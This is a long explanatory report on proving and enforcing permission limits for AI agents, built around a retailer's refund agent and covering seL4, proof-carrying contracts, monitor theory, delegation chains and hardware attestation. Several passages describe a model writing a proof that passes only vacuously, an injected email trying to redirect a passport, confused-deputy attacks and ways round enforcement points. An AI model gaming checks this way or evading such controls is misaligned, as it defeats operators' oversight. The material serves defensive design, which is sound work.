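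A language model wrote the specifications and proofs for PocketFlow, which introduced another risk, that a valid proof can fail to restrict what the program does. In a test on a second program, the model had a template of safety rules that did not fit. When it could see the program's code, it left one of the template's fields empty, so the rule about that field was true only because the field contained nothing that could break it. The proof still passed every automatic check. The equivalent for the retailer would be a proof that every entry in a list called "refunds" is below £100, when the program records its refunds somewhere else.

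An older project, the seL4 kernel, shows how an operating system can support effect exclusivity. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and decides which program may use what. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) proves that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. On seL4, a program can use a region of memory, a device or a communication channel only if it holds a capability for it, in the older sense of a permission that the program cannot forge. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood et al., 2011) proves that a program can change only what the system's access policy lets it change, and that programs cannot gain more authority than the policy gives them by passing capabilities to one another.

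Those guarantees are useful only if each program starts with the right capabilities. capDL, the capability distribution language, is a notation for listing the programs in a system and the rights each should hold. In *Formally Verified System Initialisation* (2013), Boyton, Andronick and colleagues describe a program that reads such a list, creates the components and assigns the rights. They proved that a formal model of this program always produces the listed distribution. This comes close to proving that stated low-level permissions match the enforced ones.

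On seL4, the retailer could run its agent as separate programs. The harness would hold a capability for one channel, which leads to the enforcement point. Only the payment program beyond that point could use the network and read the payment credential, so an attacker who took complete control of the harness would still have to go through the enforcement point to pay anyone. The kernel handles messages without interpreting payment amounts, so the £100 rule would need its own proof at the enforcement point. The kernel proofs also assume that the hardware works, and they cannot stop someone from using a copy of the credential on another computer.

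Most businesses run their agents on Linux, whose kernel is far larger and has no comparable proof. Moon and Varshney mention a recently disclosed kernel flaw, present for nearly a decade, that let ordinary programs gain administrative rights.

Before these results, Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy proposed a verified gatekeeper for agents, called Bastion, in *Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads*. The agent submits its commands as a short program, and a verified checker rejects any program that exceeds the policy. In their example, an access list sets the folders an agent may use, and a second AI model selects the folders that the current task does not need. The system removes those folders from the list, so a mistake by the second model cannot widen the agent's access.

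### Requiring a proof for each action

Proving an enforcement policy safe in advance is difficult if the rules interact in complicated ways. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a method in which the agent must instead prove, before each tool call, that the call keeps to an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is correct. The method relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find, and leaves finding them to the untrusted agent.

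The running example is a contract between a family and a travel agency's agent, which has to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. At every moment, total commitments must be at most €2,000 including fees, the passport may go only to the designated consulate, and every booked hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from a model and prompt that both sides chose at signing.

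In a sample session, the agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent requests a rating and gets 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded answer. It then finds another hotel with a rating of 8 and books it for €900. Later, an email instructs the agent to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock checks only whether each call keeps to the contract, so it does not have to detect the commission or recognise the email as an attack.

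The statement that the agent has to prove comes from the contract and from a model of each tool, which lists everything that might happen while the tool runs. For a tool T with input i, starting from state s, the central requirement is

for every state s′: if D(i, s, s′), then C(s′).

Here D(i, s, s′) means that, according to the tool's model, the system might pass through state s′ during the call, and C(s′) means that s′ satisfies the contract. With €900 already committed, a booking that might cost up to €1,200 could lead to a state with €2,100 committed, so the statement is false and has no proof. A booking capped at €600 leads to at most €1,500 committed, and the proof is one line of arithmetic. The agent may not see everything, so it has to prove the requirement for every state consistent with what it can see. It must also prove that the tool's model covers the call, because a call the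 model left out would have no states to check and would pass automatically.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, once a contract has started, its constraints hold at every instant until it closes, for any sequence of requests and attempted proofs. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only proofs that establish their statements.
- Each tool's model includes every state that the real tool can bring about.
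- The contract starts only in a state that satisfies it, and the Airlock's own routine keeps it satisfied between the agent's calls.
- The Airlock runs as specified, and makes a call only after checking a proof for that call.

The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's behaviour, so it covers a hijacked agent as well as an honest one. But it is about the Airlock's records, so to conclude that the family really spent no more than €2,000, Ciliberto and colleagues also assume that the records describe the world correctly and that the contract's clauses are enough to give the protection the family wants. If the agent is isolated so that it can act only through the Airlock, the assumptions can be justified once for all agents. Before signing the contract, both sides check the Airlock itself using attestation, a signed report of which software is running.

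The Airlock's timing rules would stop the refund agent from exceeding a £100 limit through two refunds that are each below it. Suppose the agent prepares two £60 refunds for the same order, each with a proof based on a record that shows no refunds yet. After the first refund, the Airlock will not accept a proof based on a record from before that refund. The agent must check the new total, and no proof can then show that another £60 fits within £100.

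For a rule this simple, though, the retailer gains little by making the agent write proofs. An ordinary comparison in the harness enforces the rule just as well, and Moon and Varshney's approach can verify that comparison once for all future requests. Proofs for each action are more useful when a rule allows many different plans and nobody can write a short test to separate good plans from bad ones. Ciliberto and colleagues' framework so far covers one agent under one contract, which someone still has to write in a formal language.

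### What verification costs

Proofs used to be too expensive for most businesses. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, of which Klein and colleagues attribute about 11 to the kernel and the rest to reusable tools and methods. Few operators could consider putting that much work into a refund agent.

AI is now reducing the work that formal proofs require. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a post from the verification company Galois, an expert reported that the coding agent Claude Code, then new, could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a person to manage the project. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it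 had found.

The seL4 proof covers a whole kernel, while the PocketFlow proof covers only one loop that handles four kinds of action, so comparing their costs would not show how much cheaper proofs have become.

Moon and Varshney's figures are still the closer guide to what an operator would spend. Each run of their proof-writing system used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge. Checking the finished proof took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. These figures come from four runs on two small programs, and a commercial harness with dozens of tools would need many more cases. But because each check takes only a few seconds, the retailer could check every new version of its harness and pay for new proof-writing only when a change breaks the old proof.

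## What does a proof of permissions leave open?

Suppose a checker confirms a proof that the harness of the retailer's refund agent limits refunds to £100 per order and £5,000 per day. The regulator still can't conclude that the agent will do no harm. Theorems rule out any general method of closing some of the remaining gaps. Better software could close others, and a few require somebody to decide what the agent ought to be doing.

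### Whether permissions can spread

The proofs described so far mostly treat the list of permissions as fixed while the agent works, but many systems let their users change it. The owner of a file can usually let a colleague read it, and an agent with an administrator's account might create new accounts or issue new keys. A regulator would want to know whether a sequence of such changes could give someone a right they should never have.

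*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models permissions as a table. Each row is a subject (a user or program), each column is an object such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. The table is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues proved that safety is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine whether the table is safe for every set of commands and every starting table.

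Their proof makes the table imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each subject represents one square of the machine's memory tape, and its rights record the symbol written there. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each command performs one step of the computation, and creating a subject lengthens the tape. A chosen right appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict for every machine whether that will happen, so none can predict every leak. For at least one particular set of commands, no algorithm can decide safety from every starting table.

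Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* corrects two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper, but the undecidability result stands. It also proves undecidability for other definitions of safety, including whether a particular user can ever obtain a particular right over a particular object.

The theorem leaves room for proofs about individual systems and for algorithms that handle restricted ones. Harrison and colleagues wrote that it should not discourage people who verify operating systems. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in the same year whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. In this model, now known as take-grant, rights spread only through a few fixed rules, such as one that lets a subject with the "take" right over another subject acquire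 that subject's rights.

| How permissions can change | Can an algorithm always decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| Any commands in the 1976 model | No |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, like AWS's policy comparisons |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes, but few realistic systems are this simple |
| Take-grant rules | Yes, quickly |

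A stated envelope should therefore say who can change the agent's permissions. If only the retailer's staff can, the refund agent has a fixed list and cannot spread its own rights. No tool can accept whatever rules an operator invents and always return a correct yes or no. If the agent may create accounts, keys or other agents, the regulator could therefore require rules for which the question is decidable, or a proof about that particular system, such as the seL4 proofs.

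### Which limits a monitor can enforce

Another theorem concerns the enforcement point itself. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that watch the steps of one run of a program and stop it if the next step would break a policy. Any policy that such a monitor can enforce meets three conditions:

1. Whether a run complies depends on that run alone.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
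3. Every breach occurs after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a policy that meets these conditions a safety property, which means roughly that it requires some specified bad thing never to happen. The £100 limit is one, and so is Schneider's example of a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. A monitor for that rule needs only two states, "has not read a file" and "has read a file", and blocks all messages in the second.

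A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can enforce a waiting period by refusing an action until the period is over, but it cannot enforce a deadline by stopping the program, because time keeps passing.

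The table applies these results to some limits that the retailer might propose.

| Proposed limit | Can a monitor of one run enforce it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No more than £100 refunded per order | Yes | It can refuse the payment that would exceed £100 |
| No refund within 24 hours of a change of address | Yes | It can refuse refunds until the time has passed |
| Every customer eventually gets a reply | No | A reply could always come later, so no finite run breaks the rule |
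| Every customer gets a reply within two days | No | It cannot stop the clock |
| Emails never reveal whom the retailer suspects of fraud | No | The answer depends on what the agent would have written to others |

The last row is an information-flow rule, which restricts what people can infer from the agent's behaviour. Suppose a customer receives an email saying that a refund will take ten days. The email reveals nothing if every customer receives the same message, but it reveals that the customer is suspected of fraud if the agent tells everyone except suspected fraudsters that refunds take two days. Nobody can tell from that email alone which case applies, so a monitor that sees only one run can't enforce this rule exactly.

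The retailer could instead enforce the stricter rule that the model never receives the list of suspects. Schneider observes that a monitor for a stricter policy also enforces the weaker one, but may also block harmless runs. Here, the agent would no longer be able to treat suspicious claims with extra care. A proof about the program's code can also sometimes establish an information-flow rule, because it covers all runs together. For an agent, such a proof has to assume that anything the model reads could influence anything it writes, so the obvious way to make the proof succeed is to keep the list from the model.

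A regulator could ask operators to write each limit so that the enforcement point can refuse a specific action at a specific moment. Duties and secrecy rules would go in a separate list and need other evidence. The distinction matters because an agent that does nothing satisfies every safety property. The retailer's proof would hold even if its agent turned down every customer who was owed money.

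### Permitted actions that add up

Fifty refunds of £100, each on a different order, reach the daily limit of £5,000. To refuse the fifty-first, the enforcement point needs a correct running total, and keeping one is an engineering problem that is easy to get wrong. If the retailer runs four copies of its harness and each keeps its own total, the agent can pay out £20,000 a day. A shared total can also fail. When it stands at £4,900, two copies may read it at the same instant and each approve a £100 refund, taking the total to £5,100. The earlier proof by induction relies on the harness handling one request at a time. To meet that condition, each copy has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step that no other copy can interrupt.

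Different actions can also be harmful together. Suppose the retailer lets its agent read supplier contracts to answer questions about warranties, and lets it email anyone who asks a question. Each permission may be reasonable on its own, but an agent with both can email a supplier's prices to a competitor. An auditor who checked the envelope one action at a time would approve both permissions.

Schneider's two-state monitor would prevent this by blocking all email after the agent has read a contract. A similar rule for orders would make the refund agent useless, since it has to read an order before writing to the customer about it. A finer rule has to track where the data goes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the agent handles only placeholders for private data, and a trusted program inserts the real values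 after checking that the recipient may have them. This works better for names and account numbers than for a contract, which the agent has to read to answer questions about it.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes limits for a whole session, including limits on the total damage an agent could cause, its irreversible effects and its mixing of data from different domains. Software outside the agent tracks the totals. Someone still has to use judgement to set the limits and decide how much damage each action might do.

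### When an agent acts for the wrong person

A "confused deputy" is a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from the programmer Norm Hardy's account of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place to store some output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing records.

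The same thing can happen to an agent whose limits hold. Suppose the retailer adds a help-desk agent, which talks to the public and cannot pay refunds but can pass requests to the refund agent. To make this work, the retailer lets the refund agent act on any order that another of the retailer's agents names. A stranger tells the help desk that the kettle on somebody else's order arrived broken and asks for £80 in store credit. The help desk passes this on, and the refund agent treats it as an instruction from another agent and issues the credit. The amount is below £100 and the daily total is below £5,000, so the proof still holds.

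Reid and colleagues warn that agents tend to assume that another agent's request has proper approval. If the system allows it, an agent without a permission may also start a new agent that has it. The information needed to catch an unapproved request is often already lost. Surapani and colleagues describe chains in which a coordinating agent gives a helper only part of the user's task, and the helper then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the user.

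Most of this is an engineering problem. The retailer can include the person behind each request in its definition of an action, so that S permits "£80 on this order, for the customer who placed it". The login system would have to supply that person's identity, and the enforcement point would check it before every payment, whichever agent sent the request. The proof could then cover this rule, but that would not help if the real customer lied about the kettle.

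### Other companies' tools and agents

A proof covers only the software that the people who wrote it could examine. When the refund agent queries a courier's system to check whether a parcel has come back, the retailer can prove what its own harness sends, but it usually cannot examine what the courier's software does next. Somebody therefore has to decide where the stated envelope ends, and that decision depends on what the regulator wants to control.

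What a proof can cover also depends on where permissions are enforced. *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026), an informational draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, compares several positions for a gateway that checks an agent's calls. A gateway in front of the tool servers misses shell commands and direct calls to other services. A gateway at the edge of the network checks every outgoing call but misses operations inside the agent's process. Neither gateway controls how another company uses the data it receives.

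Michalak's format also lets an operator permit every tool on a server with a single wildcard, which the gateway expands to all the tools the server advertises. If the courier later adds a tool for redirecting parcels, the refund agent may gain it without anyone at the retailer changing a setting. A regulator could reasonably refuse wildcards for servers the operator does not control.

#### Authority may only narrow

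Agents also hand parts of their work to other agents. The usual rule is that an agent can pass on no more authority than it has:

scope(delegate) ⊆ scope(delegator).

*DelegateGuard* (2026) gives the example of a coordinating agent that is allowed to summarise confidential contracts and send the results to the user or to internal recipients. It can appoint a helper that formats summaries and sends them only to the user. If it tries to let the helper send data to an outside web address, the system rejects the appointment before the helper receives any work.

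*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states as a theorem that applying the rule at every link guarantees that no agent in the chain has more authority than the first. The rule also avoids much of the difficulty that Harrison and colleagues found, because the first agent's permissions limit those of all its delegates, however many it creates. Speed is not an obstacle either, since cA2A, a system described in the same paper, took about 0.22 milliseconds per link to check 5,400 generated chains.

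The theorem relies on assumptions that real systems can break. One is that each credential carries the actual limits. If it carries only a name such as "refunds", the limits depend on how the receiving software interprets that name. Another is that software can determine which of two permissions is narrower. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that reading one customer's case is narrower than reading all support records, but this comparison depends on what the words mean. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) likewise concludes that the ordering of permissions remains specific to each domain. The ordering is obvious for payments, but it is harder to say whether "contact the customer about the return" is narrower than "handle the complaint".

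Narrowing each delegate's permissions does not by itself protect a shared allowance. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that two delegates can hold the same narrow permission even when only one of them may use what is left of the allowance. Michalak's procedure for checking a chain compares each delegate's spending ceiling only with the ceiling directly above it. An agent with a £5,000 ceiling could appoint ten delegates with £5,000 each, and every comparison would pass. Together they could spend £50,000 unless something else kept a common total. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* instead requires the delegates' budgets to add up to no more than the delegator has left.

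Michalak's procedure has another gap. It compares two ceilings only if both are present, then carries the delegate's ceiling forward to the next link. If one delegate's record omits the ceiling, the procedure has nothing to compare the next delegate's ceiling against, so that ceiling could be a million pounds. The draft's general rule forbids any such widening, but the procedure fails to implement the rule, so an auditor who read only the rule would miss the gap.

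Withdrawing authority also takes time. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* has each delegation record include the longest acceptable delay before a cancellation takes effect. If the retailer lowers a limit at noon and a delegate learns of it ten minutes later, E may extend outside S for those ten minutes, unless S allows for the delay. Reid and colleagues also describe helpers that keep running after the agent that started them has shut down, and recommend passing the shutdown signal to every helper and giving each a time limit in case the signal fails.

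#### Who is responsible for what

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote their August 2026 framework for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The framework divides responsibility according to the rules the interacting agents share.

| Tier | Rules in common | Who can apply controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | The retailer's help-desk and refund agents |
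| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a shared framework | Each organisation for its own agents, and the framework for contracts, message formats and shared monitoring | The retailer's and courier's agents on a returns platform |
| Open environment | No authority governs everyone | Each organisation for its own agents, with voluntary standards and public infrastructure where they exist | An unknown shopping agent that contacts the retailer |

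If an AI company runs the model behind the refund agent, the company and the retailer count as jointly deploying one agent under the framework. But if a customer sends an AI agent to ask for a refund, the retailer can leave the first tier without changing anything.

In the first tier, an auditor can ask one organisation for evidence that E ⊆ S across the whole system. In the second, each organisation needs its own stated envelope, and their contract has to specify what passes between them. A shared message format may not be enough, since Reid and colleagues warn that two firms can interpret a field labelled "authorised" differently. In an open environment, the retailer can answer only for what its own agent accepts, sends and pays.

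Mistakes are also harder to undo across a boundary. In one of the framework's examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises during the negotiations that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller now has a deal, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. This is an engineering failure, because checking the limit again before signing would have prevented it. The framework leaves legal questions to lawyers and regulators, so it does not settle who would have to pay.

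### Limits that depend on meaning

The retailer would probably like to promise that its agent pays only justified refunds. No line of code can check whether a refund is justified, because that may depend on whether the kettle arrived broken or the customer dropped it, and on how generous the retailer wants to be.

The retailer can replace the word with a condition that software can check, such as a courier's scan of the returned parcel. A proof can cover this rule, but a customer could still get a refund by returning a brick in the kettle's box, and an honest customer would get nothing if the courier forgot to scan the parcel. Someone must judge whether the substitute is close enough to the original promise. The stated envelope should then contain the substitute, "only after a return scan", because the software enforces that condition.

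*DelegateGuard* tries to make purpose checkable by attaching a label to each permission. A helper labelled for formatting summaries is allowed to work for an agent labelled for summarising contracts because someone has defined the first purpose as part of the second. Software can compare the labels, but it can't determine from them whether the helper's work serves the purpose. Surapani and colleagues consider it an open question how to describe a task in a way that is precise enough for machines and understandable to users.

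Operators find it hard to list only the good actions because they would have to plan every case, and businesses use agents partly to avoid that planning. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts ordinary programs, whose code specifies their behaviour in advance, with agents, which work out what to do from goals that are often vague. An envelope that admitted only the right decision in each case would amount to a program that did the agent's job.

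Any practical envelope therefore permits some harmful actions. The refund agent could stay within its limits and still give £5,000 a day, or £1,825,000 a year, to people who were owed nothing. It could also write to the correct address but mislead the customer about their legal rights. A tighter limit reduces the possible loss, but the agent then has to turn away more customers with good claims.

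Several agents can also cause harm together. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted pricing software, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate. These programs did not use language models, but agents would pose the same problem. Each station may set its own prices, so every price change is permitted, and an auditor who checked each station's envelope separately would find nothing wrong.

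### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want proofs to do much more than confirm permissions. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that building AI systems that provably meet human requirements is the only path to guaranteed control of very capable AI. No system, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible. They expect AI to find the proofs, which people can then verify with simple, trusted checkers.

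*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out three components of a safety guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Even a perfect proof applies to the physical world only if its symbols describe that world accurately. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that nobody could validate a world model for the dangers that worry people most, such as an engineered disease, because the world is too complex to model in enough detail and its starting conditions can't be measured well enough.

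How far this applies to permissions depends on how the limit is written. Suppose a laboratory's agent can order DNA from a supplier. If it may order only sequences on an approved list, software can check each order against the list, and the proof needs a model of the ordering software but no biology. If it may order nothing that could harm people, someone would have to predict what every possible sequence might do in a living body to prove that the agent stays within the limit, and Dickson's objection seems decisive. The experts who draw up the approved list still have to judge which sequences are safe, and the proof does not cover their judgement.

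The refund agent's limits are like the approved list. Proving them requires a model of the harness, which is a program with exact rules, and a model of the payment company's service. The second model could be wrong. If the harness sends amounts in pence and the payment company reads them as pounds, a £100 refund sent as 10,000 becomes a refund of £10,000. But the retailer can test the model by sending a small payment and checking the bank statement, and can repeat the test whenever the payment company changes its software. Nobody can run a comparable test on the effects of a new disease.

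Supporters of guaranteed safety can reply that a model can be inexact if it errs on the side of caution. Proof-Carrying Contracts takes this approach by requiring each tool's model to include everything the tool might cause. For a payment, the list is short. The refund goes through, fails, or perhaps goes through twice after a lost reply, and a proof can cover all three. A similarly cautious model of biology would have to include so many disasters that hardly any order could pass.

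The two sides therefore disagree much less about permissions than about AI safety in general. Proofs have become easier to produce, as Tegmark and Omohundro expected, and Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries are an example. Easier proofs help an operator that limits the commands its own software sends, but they do little for one that promises its agent will never cause harm. Dickson objects to the model, and that objection would stand even if proofs took no effort.

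## How can an outsider tell that the agent in use is the one that was checked?

A proof or a test covers one version of an agent's software, and operators change their software often. The retailer might fix a bug and add a tool in the same week, then switch to a newer model the following month. Before relying on an earlier proof of the £100 limit, a regulator would need to know which changes could invalidate it and whether any of them have happened.

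### What has to stay the same

The proof carries over to a later date only if five things stay as the auditor found them. A small change to any of them could let the agent refund more than £100 on an order:

- **Policy files.** An employee changes the limit from 100 to 1,000.
- **Enforcement code.** An update stops counting refunds in yen towards the order's total.
- **Tool code.** The refund tool starts adding a goodwill payment after the check.
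- **Credentials.** A developer gives the harness its own copy of the payment key.
- **Network rules.** A firewall change lets the harness contact the payment company directly.

The software underneath matters too, since a different operating system or compiler may not behave as the proof assumes.

The model can change if the proof treats it as an adversary, because such a proof covers every request any model could send. In the travel contract that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, the family never sees the agency's model, and the agency could replace it without weakening the guarantee. This is convenient for a retailer that rents its model from an AI company and may not notice every update. A regulator may still want to hear about a new model, because a more skilled one is more likely to find a flaw in the trusted base.

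Behavioural evidence, by contrast, depends on the model and its written instructions. If an auditor types 3,000 requests for excessive refunds into the chat and the agent declines them all, it might still respond differently with a new version of the model or the instructions. Mythos 5.2 behaved very differently from Mythos 5 in Anthropic's sandbox tests, so results for one version can be a poor guide to another.

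Tuan and Sanyal tie their certificate to the agent's code, its model version and the version of the ontology, a structured description of the business and its regulations that they use to generate the tests. A change to any of the three voids the certificate. Their evidence comes from simulated test cases, and they propose this rule as a design requirement but did not test it.

### Linking the checked code to the running code

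An agent's login credentials do not show which code it runs. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model on a machine that someone has tampered with. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a proof has the same weakness, because it covers a stored copy of the code but does not show that the agent a customer is dealing with runs that copy.

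An outsider can connect the two in four steps.

1. **Reproducible build.** Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into the file that a computer runs. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. The auditor compiles the source that the proof covers and compares the result with the retailer's file.
2. **Signed hash.** A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. The auditor signs a statement that the program with this hash enforces the stated limits.
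3. **Public log.** The retailer enters the hash of every release in a log that anyone can read and nobody can alter without detection. It can't then show the auditor one version and quietly release another, provided that the last step ties the running program to the log.
4. **Hardware attestation.** When the program starts, the machine computes its hash and signs a report with a key that the program's operator cannot reach. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with the auditor's.

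Customers need only the hash, so the source code can stay private if the auditor inspects it in confidence. Customers then have to trust the auditor's inspection. Formats for the reports already exist. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) cites an attestation architecture that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023 and a token format from 2025.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built the last step for agents running on Amazon's cloud. Their program wraps an agent in a guardrail, which checks its inputs and responses. For each user message x and response r, the hardware signs a report containing

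m, the hash of the wrapper program, and d = Hash(x, r).

The user checks that m matches the published program and that d matches the conversation, so nobody can attach an old report to a new answer. The researchers tried changing a line of the guardrail, a byte of the report and the text of the response, and the user's check detected every change.

The attested version was 25% to 38% slower, and producing each report took another tenth of a second. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, compared with one cent for an ordinary one. The difference is about $1,600 a year, which is unlikely to deter a business that refunds thousands of pounds a day.

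### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation shows which code a machine loaded, but that code may work poorly. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues used, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test. A user would receive an equally valid attestation report for the examples it missed. Jin and colleagues warn developers against advertising such reports as proof of safety.

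The report also covers only what the hardware measured. In their system, the developer's agent loads after the measurement, which keeps its instructions private. If that agent could run commands inside the protected area, it might bypass the guardrail, so they suggest allowing developers to add only text that cannot execute. The retailer would face a similar problem if its refund limit were in a settings file that loads later, because the report would look the same whether the limit was £100 or £1,000.

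Attestation also does not show that all requests pass through the enforcement point. The retailer's enforcement point could produce valid reports while a script on an employee's laptop uses a copy of the payment key to issue £900 refunds, which exceed the stated limit. The payment company could prevent this by accepting only refund requests signed with a key that never leaves the attested program.

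Other organisations' agents need their own reports. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that compares an agent's model, tools and instructions with approved versions before each run. The system does not repeat this check on agents that the request reaches later. The comparison runs in the same process as the monitor, so an outsider would have to trust the operator's software.

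Researchers have also broken hardware attestation itself, so even a valid report is not conclusive.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Since 2024, Apple has used all of these steps except reproducible builds in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Its promises concern privacy, for example that a server deletes a user's data after answering. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the servers run only code that Apple has signed, and that nobody can add more while they are running. Apple publishes the hashes of all this code in a public log. Before sending a request, the phone automatically encrypts it so that only servers whose attested hashes match a logged release can read it.

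Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log, download each release and run it on their own Macs. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so outsiders may know a program's hash well before they can examine the program. A payments regulator could require inspection before a program is used.

Apple publishes source code for only some components of Private Cloud Compute. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, note that without reproducible builds researchers cannot confirm that this code matches the software Apple ships. They also tested the live service by altering the tokens that a Mac sends to show it may use the system. The published code checks the signature on one of these tokens, but the service accepted the token after they overwrote the signature with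 zeros, so the check appeared to be switched off. Tokens meant for one use also worked two to five times.

These faults did not let strangers in, because each request still needed a valid token of another kind. But anyone who had read only the source would have been wrong about what the service enforced. An auditor should therefore still test an attested system by sending it forbidden requests. Outsiders have also found more serious faults. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports a flaw that let an attacker write files with the highest level of access.

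Another objection, made by the security company Trail of Bits in *PCC* (2024), is that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys that sign the reports. Apple has since partly addressed this for servers outside its own data centres. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) describes an extension to Google's cloud in which the most sensitive components need attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple alone still approves the software. InfoQ (2026) described the extension as a preview that runs alongside Apple's own servers.

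Some of the evidence has to come from people. Apple commissions quarterly reports from an independent auditor on how it sets up and protects the servers, though the auditor gives no opinion on the AI services that run on them. The retailer's position would be simpler than Apple's in one respect if it rented attested machines from a cloud company, because the business that signs the reports would be separate from the retailer, which makes the promises about refunds.

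### Tools that change under the same name

Much of an agent's tool code belongs to other people, who can change it without telling the operator. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often this happens in the public registry of MCP tool servers. The September 2026 census covered all 21,643 servers in the registry that August and compared successive published versions of the 8,900 that had more than one.

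| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the description, software packages or network address | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| A silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed | about 3,610 | 40.6% |
| A move to a different host under the same registry name | 370 | 4.2% |

The silent changes include every rewritten description, and many of these may be harmless. The moves matter more to an auditor, because an agent that connected to the old host may now be sending its data to a different machine. Kraishan believes most moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the agent's software can distinguish a routine move from a hijacking. The 370 servers are 1.7% of the registry, and the census did not count how many agents use them.

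The census understates the problem in another respect. The registry does not record the tools' own descriptions and input fields, so a tool's behaviour can change without leaving any trace there. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day, so an annual inspection would miss most changes.

Kraishan recommends pinning, in which the agent's software records a server's host and the hash of its package at first use and warns the user if either changes. The hash reveals changes to the code of a package that runs on the retailer's own machines. Pinning a remote server detects only a change of address, so the owner can replace everything behind that address without triggering a warning. For remote servers, the retailer would need attestation from the server's owner, or an enforcement point that limits what the retailer sends there.

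### Which changes should void a certificate?

If a certificate names one hash, any change to the program voids the certificate. This rule is easy to apply, but it means that a retailer loses its certificate even for promptly repairing a security flaw. When the evidence is a proof, the auditor can largely avoid this problem by repeating the quick proof check on each new build and signing the new hash if the proof still passes. Behavioural tests take longer to repeat, especially if people have to judge the results.

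Regulators have two established ways of deciding which changes need a fresh review. The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if

the first assessment did not foresee it, and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

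In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes specific future changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and the risks they bring. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

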